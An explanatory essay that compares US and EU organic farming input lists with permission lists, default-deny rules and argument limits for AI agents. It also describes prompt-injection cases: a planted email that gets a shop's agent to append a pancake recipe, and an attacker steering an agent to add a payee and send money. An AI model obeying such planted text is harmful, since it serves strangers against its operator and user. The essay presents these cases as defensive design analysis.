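# Organic Input Lists as a Model for AI Agent Permissions

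## How organic rules permit inputs and how AI agents get permissions

Organic farming standards are rules for growing and processing food that will be sold as organic. Many of the rules cover inputs, meaning the fertilisers, pesticides, animal medicines, feed additives and food ingredients that a farmer or processor brings in from outside. Governments control inputs mostly with lists. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that acts by calling software tools, such as programs that send email or edit files, and reading the results. Whoever deploys an agent must also decide what it may do, and usually does so with lists too.

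The people who draft organic law have worked in public for more than three decades on problems that people who deploy AI agents now face. These include how to treat something the list does not name and how to allow an exception while keeping the rule.

### The American National List

The Organic Foods Production Act of 1990, in the U.S. Code's *Organic Certification* chapter, governs which products may be sold as organic. Its stated purposes are to set national standards for marketing organic products, assure consumers that those products meet a consistent standard, and ease trade between states. A farmer who uses a weedkiller banned in organic farming but sells the crop as ordinary produce does not break the Act. To sell the crop as organic, the farmer must have grown it without synthetic chemicals, except where the Act provides otherwise, on land that has received no prohibited substance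 for the three years before harvest. The farmer must also follow an organic plan, a written account of how the farm works, agreed with the farm's certifier.

The National List contains the exceptions to the ban on synthetics, along with a smaller number of natural substances that organic farmers may not use. The section of the Act reproduced in OpenJurist's *7 USC 6517* requires the list to itemise substances "by specific use or application", so each entry covers a substance for a particular purpose. Synthetic vitamin D3, for example, is on the crop list as a rodenticide. That entry does not allow a farmer to put it on the soil, though a different entry allows vitamins C and E there.

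The current text is in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated edition of its regulations, under *The National List of Allowed and Prohibited Substances*. The list has six sections.

| Section | What it names | Effect of an entry | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205.601 | Synthetic substances for crops | Permits | Elemental sulfur, insecticidal soaps, pheromones |
| 205.602 | Natural substances for crops | Prohibits | Arsenic, rotenone, strychnine |
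| 205.603 | Synthetic substances for livestock | Permits | Vaccines, aspirin |
| 205.604 | Natural substances for livestock | Prohibits | Strychnine, the only entry |
| 205.605 | Non-agricultural substances in processed food, natural or synthetic | Permits | Baking soda, xanthan gum |
| 205.606 | Non-organic agricultural ingredients in processed food | Permits, if no organic form is commercially available | Cornstarch, gelatin, carnauba wax |

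The Secretary of Agriculture has legal authority over the list, but in practice the National Organic Standards Board, a volunteer panel, recommends changes and the National Organic Program, an office of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), drafts them. The Secretary appoints the Board's members, who include growers, food handlers, retailers, environmentalists, scientists, certifiers and consumer advocates. The Program may reject a Board recommendation to add a substance, but according to USDA's *Organic 101* (2020) it cannot add one that the Board has not recommended. Anyone may petition the Board for a change. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute, *Title 7, §6517*, an entry lapses unless the Board reviews it within five years and the Secretary renews it. Certifiers, which the Act calls "certifying agents", are state or private bodies that USDA accredits, and they exercise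 day-to-day control.

### Half denylist, half positive list

The USDA blog post summarizes the basic organic rule as "allow natural substances and prohibit synthetic", with exceptions on the National List. This is a fair summary for farming but a poor one for food processing. People often shorten it to say that organic means natural things only. Another common description, that organic farmers may use only what is on an approved list, is wrong.

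In computer security, a denylist permits everything except what it names, while an allowlist, usually called a positive list in organic rules, forbids everything except what it names. US crop and livestock production uses both, under the regulation that sets the defaults, eCFR's *Allowed and prohibited substances, methods, and ingredients in organic production and handling*. Natural substances are subject to a denylist, with ten entries for crops and one for livestock, and synthetic substances are subject to a positive list. Processing uses only a positive list, so a non-organic ingredient or additive needs an entry whether it is natural or not.

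Organic rules treat mined gypsum, which is calcium sulfate, differently as a farm input and as a food ingredient. A farmer may spread it on a field because nothing in section 205.602 prohibits it, but a tofu maker may put it into an organic product only because section 205.605 lists it. If USDA deleted that entry, the tofu maker would have to stop using gypsum, while the farmer could continue.

Before anyone can consult the list for a farm input, someone has to decide whether the input is synthetic. Under the Act, a substance is synthetic if a chemical process makes it, or if a process chemically changes something extracted from a plant, animal or mineral source. Naturally occurring biological processes do not count, which is why section 205.605 lists citric acid from microbial fermentation as a natural substance. An unlisted farm input is allowed if it is natural and prohibited if it is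 synthetic.

Separately from the lists, the regulation bars all use of sewage sludge, ionizing radiation and "excluded methods" (chiefly genetic engineering), with a narrow exception for vaccines.

The rule for natural substances is also more restrictive than the word "denylist" suggests. According to USDA's *The National List*, a certifier must approve every substance before an organic operation uses it, including substances the list doesn't mention. An entry on the list also does not override other laws. The preamble to the original rule, USDA's *The National List of Allowed and Prohibited Substances*, explains that an entry does not authorise a pesticide use that is missing from the product's legally binding label.

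### The European Union's restrictive lists

The EU puts natural substances on its positive lists as well. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/848, the basic EU law on organic production, lets the European Commission authorise products for particular purposes and place them in "restrictive lists". The consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's legal database, lists seven such purposes in farming and storage: active substances in pesticides, fertilisers and soil conditioners, non-organic feed materials, feed additives, and three kinds of cleaning and disinfection. Three more cover processed food and yeast.

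The lists are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1165* (2021), most recently amended with effect from January 2026. Only the active substances in Annex I may go into pesticides for organic use, and only the products in Annex II may be used as fertilisers. The regulation restricts feed, food additives and wine in the same way.

The EU lists cover natural products as well as synthetic ones. Under Article 24, listed products should be of plant, algal, animal, microbial or mineral origin unless such sources fall short in quantity or quality, or no alternative exists. The article allows chemically synthesised products only where its preferred inputs would contribute to unacceptable environmental impacts. To use gypsum, an American farmer has to check whether any rule prohibits it, while a European farmer has to check whether Annex II lists it.

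Even the European lists do not cover every ingredient. In a pesticide, only the active substance needs an organic listing, while the other ingredients, called co-formulants, need only ordinary EU authorisation. Similarly, the US list allows inert pesticide ingredients in a category that the Environmental Protection Agency labelled "of minimal concern", without naming each one.

The Commission has postponed until 1 January 2028 its rule that only listed cleaning products may be used. Until then, operators may keep using products authorised under earlier EU rules or national law. A proposed amendment would drop the list entirely for food-processing and storage sites. Operators there could instead use what is on the market, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain production, labelling and certification rules*. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European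 Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives the reasons: there are a great many cleaning products on the market, sites and machines differ widely, and operators must clean equipment as its manufacturer specifies.

Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the wider amendment in October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Council and Parliament strike deal on updated measures to support organic farming* (2026). Parliament gave its final approval on 24 November, by 486 votes to 39 with 140 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens organic logo rules for imports, doubles exemptions for small sellers* (2026). The adopted text will show whether the deletion survived. Either way, the proposal is a problem for anyone who hopes to copy organic lists into software. Experienced list-writers wanted to give up a positive list because the products and the places of use were too varied,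 and AI agents' tool calls vary much more than disinfectants do.

### Agents, tools and tool calls

A language model on its own produces text. To make it act, a developer supplies descriptions of tools, each with a name and the details it needs. The model then writes a structured request to use one. The host, the ordinary program around the model, carries out the request and returns the result, which the model considers in choosing its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle and argues that security decisions belong at the moment of the request.

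A tool call is one such request together with its arguments, such as a file path, a recipient or an amount. For example, a request to send a particular text to a particular address is a call to an email tool. Surapani and colleagues define the term to cover reading as well as writing, so an agent that looks up a customer's address makes a call, as does one that pays a bill. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting models to tools. They cite a study of public repositories for the protocol that identified 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, far more than the number of entries on the National List.

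A permission is a rule that determines whether the host carries out a call. The model can only request calls, so the host can refuse any request, however it is worded. Security engineers call this checkpoint a policy enforcement point.

Permissions differ from credentials. A mail agent typically holds a password or access token that may open everything its user can reach in the mailbox. This credential shows whose account the agent is using, but not whether the user wanted a particular message sent to a particular person. Surapani and colleagues therefore want every call checked when it is made, rather than broad trust granted once at the start. Their paper is a review of 89 sources, not an experiment, so it is better evidence for where the weak points lie than for how well any one design holds up.

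Two parties usually have a say in an agent's permissions. The operator, the organisation that deploys the agent, chooses the tools, supplies the credentials and sets the policy. The user gives the agent its task and may ask for something the operator's policy forbids. An operator may also offer tools that a particular user has no right to use. There is no standing board or public comment period, and an operator can rewrite the whole list of permissions in an afternoon.

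### Allow, deny and ask

Agent software commonly sorts calls into three lists. Suppose a farm shop connects an agent to its email and order book. The host carries out calls on the allowlist without asking, so the owner might put reading messages and looking up orders there. The host refuses calls on the denylist, which could include deleting orders. For calls on the ask-list, which could include sending replies and issuing refunds, the host shows the owner the call and waits for a yes or a no. If a call matches more than one list, the strictest one usually applies.

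Some calls will match no list. For example, the agent might try to change the shop's opening hours, which the owner never thought about. Under default deny, the host refuses any call that no entry permits, an application of an older security principle called fail-safe defaults. Another host might allow the call or ask for approval. The default is chosen separately from the lists, so two agents with identical lists can have very different powers.

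### Prompt injection

The owner asks the agent to summarise the morning's messages. In one of them, a stranger has written that any AI assistant reading it should finish with a pancake recipe. The agent summarises two orders and a complaint, then adds a pancake recipe.

Prompt injection is text planted in what an agent reads to steer it into actions its user did not ask for. It can work because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's message as the same kind of text, with no reliable marker of which parts carry authority. Giving an agent permission to read an inbox therefore also gives outsiders a way to write to the agent.

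Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation. The stranger has no access to the shop's order book but can use the agent's access by planting the sentence. Computer scientists have long called this general pattern the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who has no right to it.

A pancake recipe is harmless, but the same trick might have cost money if the owner had put refunds on the allowlist. A permission list does not stop the model from following the planted sentence, but it limits what the model can do next. Farm inputs have no real equivalent of the planted sentence. A supplier can mislabel a sack of lime, but the lime itself contains no instructions that could persuade the farmer to buy something else.

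### The parts side by side

Some of the pairs below fit better than others. A condition on a substance works much like a limit on a call's arguments. Inspection matches the host's checks less closely, because an inspector visits a farm from time to time, while the host can examine every call before it runs. The ask-list resembles both a case-by-case exception under organic rules and the certifier's approval of an input before its first use.

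| Part | Organic rules | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Default | US farming: unlisted natural substances pass, unlisted synthetics do not. US processing and the EU's restrictive lists: no entry, no use | Default deny, or a denylist with everything else permitted |
| Entry | A substance for a stated use, such as ferric phosphate as slug bait | A tool or action, such as reading the order book |
| Condition | An annotation, such as ethylene gas only "for regulation of pineapple flowering" | A limit on arguments, such as refunds up to a set amount |
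| Admission | US: petition, Board recommendation, federal rulemaking. EU: a dossier from a member state, then a Commission decision | The operator or user adds the tool to the allowlist |
| Exception | EU: a member state may authorise a scarce non-organic ingredient for up to six months, renewable twice | A person approves one call |
| Expiry | US: the entry lapses without review and renewal within five years | An end date on the permission, if the operator sets one |
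| Inspection | Certifiers check operations, and USDA may inspect both operations and certifiers | The host checks each call and keeps a log for later review |

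## What happens to anything the list does not name

When the farm shop's agent requests an action that is on none of the owner's lists, the host applies its default rule. It refuses the call under default deny and permits it under default allow, along with anything else the owner forgot to forbid. Most of what an agent with many tools could do is unlisted.

### Fail-safe defaults

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for mechanisms that control access to stored information. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is the principle behind default deny, which means refusing anything the list does not name. They credited it to a suggestion E. Glaser made in 1965.

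They argued that the designers of a large system will think about some objects badly or not at all, and that it is safer if programs can't reach those objects. They also considered how mistakes are discovered. Suppose the shop's owner misspells the name of the order-lookup tool on the allowlist. The host refuses every lookup, the agent reports that it can't find any orders, and the owner soon corrects the spelling. If the owner misspells the order-deletion tool on a denylist, the host finds no match and permits deletions. Because the agent rarely has a reason to delete an order, nothing looks wrong, and the owner may learn of the mistake only when orders disappear.

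Saltzer and Schroeder wrote only that mistakes in an allowlist "tend" to block too much and mistakes in a blocklist to allow too much, and they offered all eight of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A missing or misspelt entry in an allowlist blocks something the owner meant to allow, but an entry that is too generous allows too much. If the owner means to allow refunds up to 50 dollars and types 500, the allowlist will permit the larger refunds, and no customer will complain.

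### Allowlists on ordinary computers

Organisations have long tried default deny on office computers, where it is called application allowlisting, or whitelisting in older documents and application control in Australian ones. An administrator lists the programs that may run, and the computer blocks all others. Antivirus software traditionally works the other way, blocking programs it recognises as bad and letting the rest run.

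*Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advised US federal agencies that whitelisting could be significantly more effective than antivirus software against unknown malware. Attackers were increasingly writing malware for particular targets, and a list of known bad programs can't include one that nobody has seen before.

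The products Sedgewick and colleagues described offered three ways to handle a program that was on neither an allowlist nor a denylist: block it, ask a person, or let it run. Agent hosts have the same three choices. Most products also had an audit mode, which let everything run and kept a log. Sedgewick and colleagues strongly recommended starting in such a monitoring mode, partly to see how the product reacted to software updates. An agent's operator could do the same and count how many legitimate calls default deny would have refused.

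Much of the work of maintaining an allowlist comes from software changes. An administrator can build the first list by scanning a freshly installed machine. But when a software maker issues a security patch, the patched file no longer matches its entry, and the computer may block it. To avoid this, administrators can name trusted updaters, whose new files are added to the list automatically. Administrators also need to remove old entries, because otherwise outdated versions with known security holes can still run.

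For these reasons, Sedgewick and colleagues did not recommend allowlisting everywhere. It suits a public kiosk that runs only a web browser, and they strongly recommended it for machines at high risk of attack. They thought it generally infeasible for home and small-office computers, which no one manages centrally. For ordinary managed offices, they advised weighing the security gain against the harm to operations, and warned that someone would have to maintain the list. NIST's later requirements for organisations that handle sensitive federal information, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, accept either an allowlist or a denylist but describe allowlisting as the stronger policy.

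Australia went further. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, has published guidance on application control since 2011. ASD (2011) ranks application control among the most effective ways to secure a system and includes it in the Essential Eight, a set of baseline defences. Central government bodies have had to reach Maturity Level 2 on all eight since July 2022. According to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*, 25% of government entities had reached that level in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. The 2024 fall followed stricter requirements, including for application control, introduced in November 2023.

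These figures cover all eight defences together, so they don't show how many agencies failed on application control alone, but Information Age's *Govt agencies fail to report cyber incidents* names it among the defences where agencies lagged most. Nearly 60% of agencies said old technology was their main obstacle to putting the eight defences in place. Default deny is evidently hard to implement, even for governments that have made it compulsory.

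A default-deny design may also contain a denylist. ASD's *Application control*, a template for documenting a system's settings, restricts programs, scripts and installers to an approved set and adds Microsoft's recommended blocklist. The combination makes sense when the approved entries are broad. An administrator who approves everything from one software publisher may still want to exclude a few of that publisher's programs.

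An agent is a harder case than an office computer or a kiosk that runs the same program every day, because it puts together different calls for each task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer knows what the app is for and can request suitable permissions when the user installs it, but an agent gets its purpose from a sentence the user has just typed. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write on the site. A list has to change with every task to fit closely, because a fixed list will either refuse useful calls or permit unnecessary ones.

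### When refusing is cheaper

The choice of default depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of unlisted actions that are harmful, H the average cost of carrying out a harmful one, and B the average cost of blocking a harmless one. If the host permits everything unlisted, each unlisted action costs p × H on average. If the host refuses everything unlisted, each costs (1 − p) × B. Refusal is cheaper when

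p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) > B / H

The left side of the rearranged version is the odds that an unlisted action is harmful.

Suppose a wrongly blocked action costs the farm shop 5 dollars of the owner's time and a harmful one costs 10,000 dollars. B/H is then 0.0005, so default deny costs less when more than about 1 unlisted action in 2,000 is harmful. If ten of 10,000 unlisted actions were harmful, default allow would cost the shop 100,000 dollars and default deny 49,950. If only two were harmful, default allow would be cheaper, at 20,000 dollars compared with 49,990 for default deny.

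The threshold depends heavily on the costs. If a blocked call makes the agent abandon an afternoon's work, B might be 200 dollars, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 50. For an agent that can only edit drafts, H might be 20 dollars. If B is again 5 dollars, refusal is worthwhile only if more than one in five unlisted actions is harmful. Default deny therefore makes more sense for an agent that handles refunds than for one that edits drafts.

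The formula leaves out the work of maintaining the list and the option of asking a person about each unlisted call. It also uses averages, so a shop that could survive one loss of 10,000 dollars but not five in a month should refuse at a lower p than the formula gives. The inputs are hard to estimate because they describe actions that nobody considered when writing the list.

### When an attacker picks the action

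Estimating p from experience, as a shop might estimate the share of eggs that arrive cracked, is reasonable when harm comes from accidents. But prompt injection lets an attacker influence which action the agent requests, and the attacker will choose a harmful one even if it is the only one among 2,000 unlisted actions. Among requests that an attacker has steered, p is therefore close to 1 as long as some unlisted action serves the attacker's purpose.

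The overall p then depends mainly on how often attackers succeed in steering the agent. If they cause 1 in 500 unlisted requests, p is already about four times the shop's threshold, even if all the other requests are harmless.

The default also affects how often people plant text, because doing so is more worthwhile where unlisted actions go through. An operator who has seen almost no harmful requests in a year of default deny can't assume the rate would stay low after switching to default allow.

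Hiding the list is a poor defence. Under open design, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of how it works. They also thought it unrealistic to maintain secrecy for any widely distributed system.

Under default deny, an attacker can choose only among actions that someone has permitted. The amount of protection depends on the entries, since one entry for a general-purpose tool such as a shell can permit almost anything.

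Organic farmers rarely face someone who looks for the most harmful unlisted substance and tricks them into using it. American rules allow unlisted natural substances, and the risk depends on which ones farmers are likely to want. An AI agent's operator has to consider the worst unlisted action, because someone may trick the agent into taking it.

### How denylists hold up

A denylist that named every harmful action would leave an attacker none to choose, but people rarely write one that complete. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) examined 1,709 real denylists for agents that run typed commands and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of them did not fully block the operations they were meant to block.

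Roy's records in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) show how such a list grows. A coding agent was working on a program that simulates fluid flow, and some of the program's files contained unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, has to read those files, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine. Roy kept a denylist to protect just two locations on the computer and revised it four times in five weeks.

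| Version of the list | Rules | Command names covered | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 10 | |
| First revision | 488 | 128 | 118 |
| Second revision | 540 | 141 | 13 |
| Third revision | 556 | 145 | 4 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 145 | 0 |

The fourth revision gives reason to doubt that the list was nearly finished, even though the number of new names was falling. It added 30 rules because the list had blocked fifteen commands for protected directories but not for protected files. The script that generated the rules kept a separate set of commands for each, and nothing compared the two sets. Saltzer and Schroeder described this kind of quiet failure. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected targets, which closes that particular gap.

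A list of this size is also hard to audit. Roy contrasts it with type enforcement, a scheme that W. Earl Boebert and Richard Kain published in 1985. They sorted programs and files into categories and wrote a table of what each category of program could do to each category of file. The system refused any action the table did not list, and the table was short enough for an auditor to read. Roy writes that a denylist "permits whatever it omits", and nobody can check hundreds of rules for omissions by reading them.

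The denylist also blocked legitimate work. Over seven weeks of ordinary research, Roy counted 64 refusals. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line, and the host refused the whole line even though only one command broke a rule. A typical line deleted an old build folder, then configured and compiled the program again, and the rule against deletion stopped all three steps. Only four of the 64 refusals were classified under protected files, though the sorting method makes that a lower bound. Nearly all the others came from rules that confined the agent to certain places or stopped destructive commands.

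An allowlist that judged whole lines would have had the same trouble with a chain containing one unlisted command. The 54 refusals are therefore better evidence against judging whole lines than against denylists. They also show that B is above zero under a denylist too, so an operator who chooses one to avoid interruptions may still face some. The evidence comes from one researcher with one set-up, and Roy cautions that the counts can't be used to estimate a rate.

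### Different defaults for different classes

If a host can sort unlisted actions into a safer class and a riskier one, it can permit the safer actions by default and refuse the riskier ones.

In the farm shop example, refusing all 10,000 unlisted actions, ten of them harmful, cost 49,950 dollars. The shop could instead permit actions that only read information and refuse those that change something. If there are 8,000 reads and 2,000 changes, and nine of the ten harmful actions are changes, permitting the reads costs 10,000 dollars for the one harmful read, and refusing the changes costs 9,955 dollars. The total is 19,955 dollars, less than half the cost of refusing everything. But if five of the harmful actions are reads, the same policy costs 59,975 dollars, more than refusing everything, so sorting actions by class saves money only if the class predicts harm well.

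#### Natural and synthetic inputs

The American split between natural and synthetic farm inputs is a default of this kind, and it has caused confusion. The National List doesn't name permitted natural materials, such as feather meal, fish meal and botanical pesticides. According to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, people in the industry therefore reached inconsistent decisions about what they could use.

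USDA's *Classification of Materials* (2016) was an attempt to settle such cases. The test is how someone made the substance. A material extracted from a natural source stays natural if it meets three conditions:

- It has not turned into a different substance through chemical change.
- It is still in a form that occurs in nature.
- Any synthetic material used in the extraction is gone, at least to the point of having no technical or functional effect in the final product.

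Under a special rule for heat, burning plant or animal matter leaves a natural product, while heating a mineral until it reacts makes a synthetic one. USDA's *Decision Tree for Classification of Materials as Synthetic or Nonsynthetic* (2016) classifies several materials as examples. Limestone is natural, but heating it produces quicklime, which is synthetic. Wood ash is natural, although burning wood changes its chemistry thoroughly. Liquid fish fertiliser becomes synthetic when the maker adjusts its acidity with phosphoric acid, and newspaper is also synthetic.

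The default depends on whether a substance is natural or synthetic, not on how dangerous it is. Arsenic, lead salts and strychnine are natural, so the regulation has to prohibit them by name. It also has to name newspaper to permit it as a mulch and for compost, because newspaper is synthetic. Even the same compound can be allowed or prohibited depending on its source. Mined gypsum is natural and allowed, but USDA's *Appendix of Prohibited Materials for Organic Crop Production* (2024) includes the synthetic form of calcium sulfate.

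The appendix is a denylist, but unlike most denylists, its gaps mostly do no harm. USDA offers it for reference and doesn't claim that it is complete. A synthetic substance it omits is still prohibited unless the National List permits it. An agent's operator could likewise publish a list of common refusals to save users time. If the agent denies by default, leaving an action off that list would not permit it.

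Sorting by origin works fairly well in farming because the exceptions are manageable. Ten entries are enough to prohibit the unacceptable natural substances for crops, and a certifier looks at each input before a farmer first uses it. The distinction also matters for reasons besides safety. People who buy organic food are partly paying for farming that avoids synthetic chemicals, so they would care whether an input was natural or synthetic even if that predicted harm poorly. Operators have no such reason to sort tool calls, so they should judge a class only by how well it separates harmful calls from harmless ones.

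#### Reading and writing

Agent software often lets an agent look things up without permission but not change, send or delete anything. This is appealing because a lookup leaves the shop's records unchanged, so the owner has nothing to undo.

But reading alone can do harm. Saltzer and Schroeder treated unauthorised release of information and unauthorised modification as separate kinds of security violation. With the fluid-flow program, an agent that opened one of the protected files would change nothing, but an unpublished model would have left the machine. Passwords and customers' addresses could leak the same way. A host that permits every read by default protects the shop's records from damage but doesn't keep them private.

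Reading also exposes the agent to other people's text. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, lists web pages, tool results and comments on proposed code changes as places where instructions to an agent can arrive. The host can't simply tell the agent to ignore all instructions it reads because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, the agent has to be influenced by a tool's documentation to learn to use the tool. They describe eleven real attacks on agents, several of which leaked data.

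Most reads, like most natural substances, are harmless, but some are dangerous enough to need their own rule. Arsenic is always poisonous, so regulators can name it once. The danger of a read depends on what the agent finds, which can change overnight. An inbox that held only orders yesterday may contain a planted message this morning, even though the agent reads it with the same tool and arguments, under the same entry on the list.

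Sorting reads by what the agent is reading would help. The shop's owner could permit unlisted reads of the price list, which only the owner can edit and which customers see anyway. Unlisted reads would stay blocked for passwords, because they are secret, and for outside websites, because strangers write them. These classes are a better guide to harm than the word "read" alone, though someone has to label each source and keep the labels current. A default for each read also doesn't address what happens when an agent combines private records with a stranger's text after being permitted to read both.

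Even the basic distinction is hard to apply to some tools. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing. One click might open a page, and another might place an order. A host that receives only a click's screen coordinates can't tell them apart. They describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, where the difference is visible. It does this using information supplied by the sites' developers.

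Any such scheme also needs a rule for calls the host can't classify. Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the host should treat these calls as part of the restricted class. Otherwise a call with no label would be allowed by default, like a call missing from a denylist.

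## What a list entry permits

Default deny stops the farm shop's agent from doing anything the owner hasn't listed. It has no effect on calls that match an entry, and an entry might permit as little as one payment to one supplier or as much as every command the computer can run.

What an entry permits varies much less on the National List than on a list of agent tools. Many National List entries carry conditions, and a chemical has much the same properties wherever a farmer uses it. A tool's effects depend more on where an agent uses it, which is the main reason a list that works for farm inputs may fail for agents.

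### Conditions on a substance

Under the current eCFR text, a farmer may use copper sulfate in at least five ways, with different conditions on each.

| Use of copper sulfate | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Killing algae in flooded rice fields | One application per field in any 24 months, at a rate that does not raise the soil's copper above its baseline |
| Killing tadpole shrimp, a rice pest | The same |
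| Controlling crop disease | The farmer must minimise the build-up of copper in the soil |
| Supplying copper as a plant nutrient | A soil test, tissue test or other approved method must show a deficiency. No use as a weedkiller or defoliant |
| Treating livestock externally | None beyond the use itself |

The annotations on the two rice entries cover purpose, crop, timing and amount. They limit the amount by soil tests for copper rather than by a fixed number of kilograms. Applications must not raise the test results above their starting level over a period that the farmer and the certifier agree on.

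No synthetic listed in the crop section may contribute to contamination of crops, soil or water. Farmers may use most of the listed pest-control substances only when the methods prescribed elsewhere in the regulation prove insufficient.

Peracetic acid, a disinfectant, has simpler annotations. Farmers may use it on equipment, seed and planting material, and against fire blight, a bacterial disease of fruit trees. Hydrogen peroxide products may also contain it if the label gives a concentration of no more than 6%. A certifier can check that percentage without visiting the farm, whereas checking the copper condition takes repeated soil tests.

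In May 2026 the National Organic Standards Board asked how certifiers verify the copper annotation. According to the Organic Trade Association's *Spring 2026 National Organic Standards Board Meeting Report* (2026), commenters said that copper levels go up and down, so a soil test doesn't necessarily show build-up. They also called the 24-month limit arbitrary. The Board was considering an amendment that would strike everything except the two purposes. In June, according to the National Organic Standards Board's *Crops Subcommittee (CS) Notes* (2026), a member asked whether the limit on rates was useful or just made things harder for farmers and certifiers. The subcommittee still wanted to keep copper sulfate on the list because it saw no viable alternative.

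An annotation can also be unclear. The livestock list permits chlorine for "disinfecting and sanitizing facilities and equipment", then limits the chlorine left in the water. The National Organic Standards Board's *Spring 2026 Meeting Packet* (2026) explains that some organisations took this to allow treatment of the animals' drinking water, and others disagreed. The Organic Materials Review Institute (OMRI), which reviews products for organic use, petitioned for clearer wording, and the Board voted 10–0 to mention drinking water explicitly. An agent's host would apply one reading of an unclear permission every time, though not necessarily the one the operator intended.

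### How far a substance varies

Regulators can review copper sulfate once and apply the result to every farm because the compound is the same on all of them. Its toxicity and its tendency to build up in soil don't depend on who bought it. The conditions in the list entry then cover how much can be used and where.

Local conditions affect how well some substances work. Potassium hypochlorite, a relative of household bleach, disinfects irrigation water. The National Organic Standards Board's *2027 Crops Sunset Reviews* (2026) reports that the form of chlorine that predominates below pH 7.5 is 20 to 30 times as effective a sanitiser as the form favoured above it. The same dose can therefore work much better on one farm than on another. The entry accounts for this by capping the chlorine that remains in the water, whatever the starting dose.

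Recycled paper, which farmers may use as mulch, varies in composition because it retains inks and adhesives from earlier use. The list entry excludes glossy paper and coloured inks, but the National Organic Standards Board describes sustained concern about what else the paper contains and how it might affect the soil.

Formulated products vary too. A farmer rarely buys a pure pesticide. The bottle also holds solvents, stabilisers, preservatives and other ingredients called "inert", which means only that they aren't there to kill the pest. *Inert Ingredients in Pesticides for Organic Production* (2022), a notice from the USDA's Agricultural Marketing Service, which runs the organic programme, says labels don't usually name them. The National List allows them through two entries that refer to old Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists. One list has about 870 substances, and the other has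 about 1,850, which farmers may use only in dispensers that give off insect scents.

The Agricultural Marketing Service said it admitted whole lists at once so that farmers could keep using most of the products certifiers had already approved, and because reviewing every ingredient would probably have exceeded the available resources. The agency didn't know how many of the ingredients organic farms were using, but thought the number was fairly small.

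The EPA last updated the lists in 2004. More concerning, the 870 substances include nonylphenol ethoxylates, which disrupt hormones and may harm wildlife. The National Organic Standards Board thinks these would probably fail an individual review, but in January 2026 it voted 13–0 against removing the entry, so that farmers would not lose products while USDA drafted a replacement.

The Board had already recommended two replacements. One would name each permitted ingredient. The other would admit every inert ingredient that the EPA exempts from residue limits, except two chemical families, one of which includes the nonylphenol ethoxylates. The first takes more work to write and maintain, but the second relies on someone to think of every family that should be excluded. A broad agent permission with a list of exceptions carries the same risk of omission.

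A list entry can allow a substance but prohibit some forms of it. Pear ester is an attractant that fruit growers use against codling moth. They used it for years under the entry for pheromones, until the National Organic Standards Board decided that it wasn't a pheromone. In May 2026 the Board (2026) voted to give it its own entry, with the annotation "Microencapsulated formulations prohibited". Those formulations scatter the substance in tiny plastic capsules.

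Tool calls vary far more than any of these products. The same payment tool can settle a 40-dollar bill for egg boxes or empty the shop's bank account, depending only on the arguments. The tool can also change while its name stays the same. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* pointed out that a user can inspect a locally installed tool and lock its version, but the company behind a remote tool can change how the tool behaves at any time after the user approves it.

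### One payment entry in four forms

Suppose the farm shop has $40,000 in the bank and regularly pays a feed mill, a packaging firm and a courier. The owner wants the agent to pay these bills without asking each time.

Let E be the set of calls that an entry permits, and let h(c) be the harm that a call c would do. An attacker who can steer the agent will look for the worst call in the set, so the most that a single call can cost the shop is

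max h(c), over all c in E

Adding a condition removes calls from E, so the maximum can't rise. It falls only if the condition removes the worst calls. A rule against weekend payments would remove many possible payments but leave the worst case unchanged, because an attacker could take the same money on a Monday.

The table shows four versions of the entry, each adding a condition to the one before.

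| Entry | Largest single payment | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool's name | 40,000 dollars, to anyone | A transfer of the whole balance to a stranger |
| Name, with a list of three payees | 40,000 dollars, to a known supplier | A feed bill with two extra zeros |
| Name, payees, and a ceiling of 2,000 dollars per payment | 2,000 dollars, to a known supplier | The same 2,000-dollar payment made 20 times |
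| Name, payees, ceiling, and a matching approved invoice | The largest approved invoice not yet paid, up to 2,000 dollars | A false bill that the owner approved |

The list of payees doesn't reduce the largest possible payment, but it limits who can receive it. If the agent overpays the feed mill, the owner can call and ask for the money back, but a thief is unlikely to return it. The list should hold account numbers, because a stranger can open an account under a name much like the mill's. The agent must also be unable to change the list. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a message instructing it to add a new payee before paying, which would make the second form no safer than the first.

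The ceiling limits each payment but not the total, which needs a separate limit. It will also block some genuine bills. If the mill charges 2,300 dollars for winter feed, the owner has to pay it personally or approve it as an exception.

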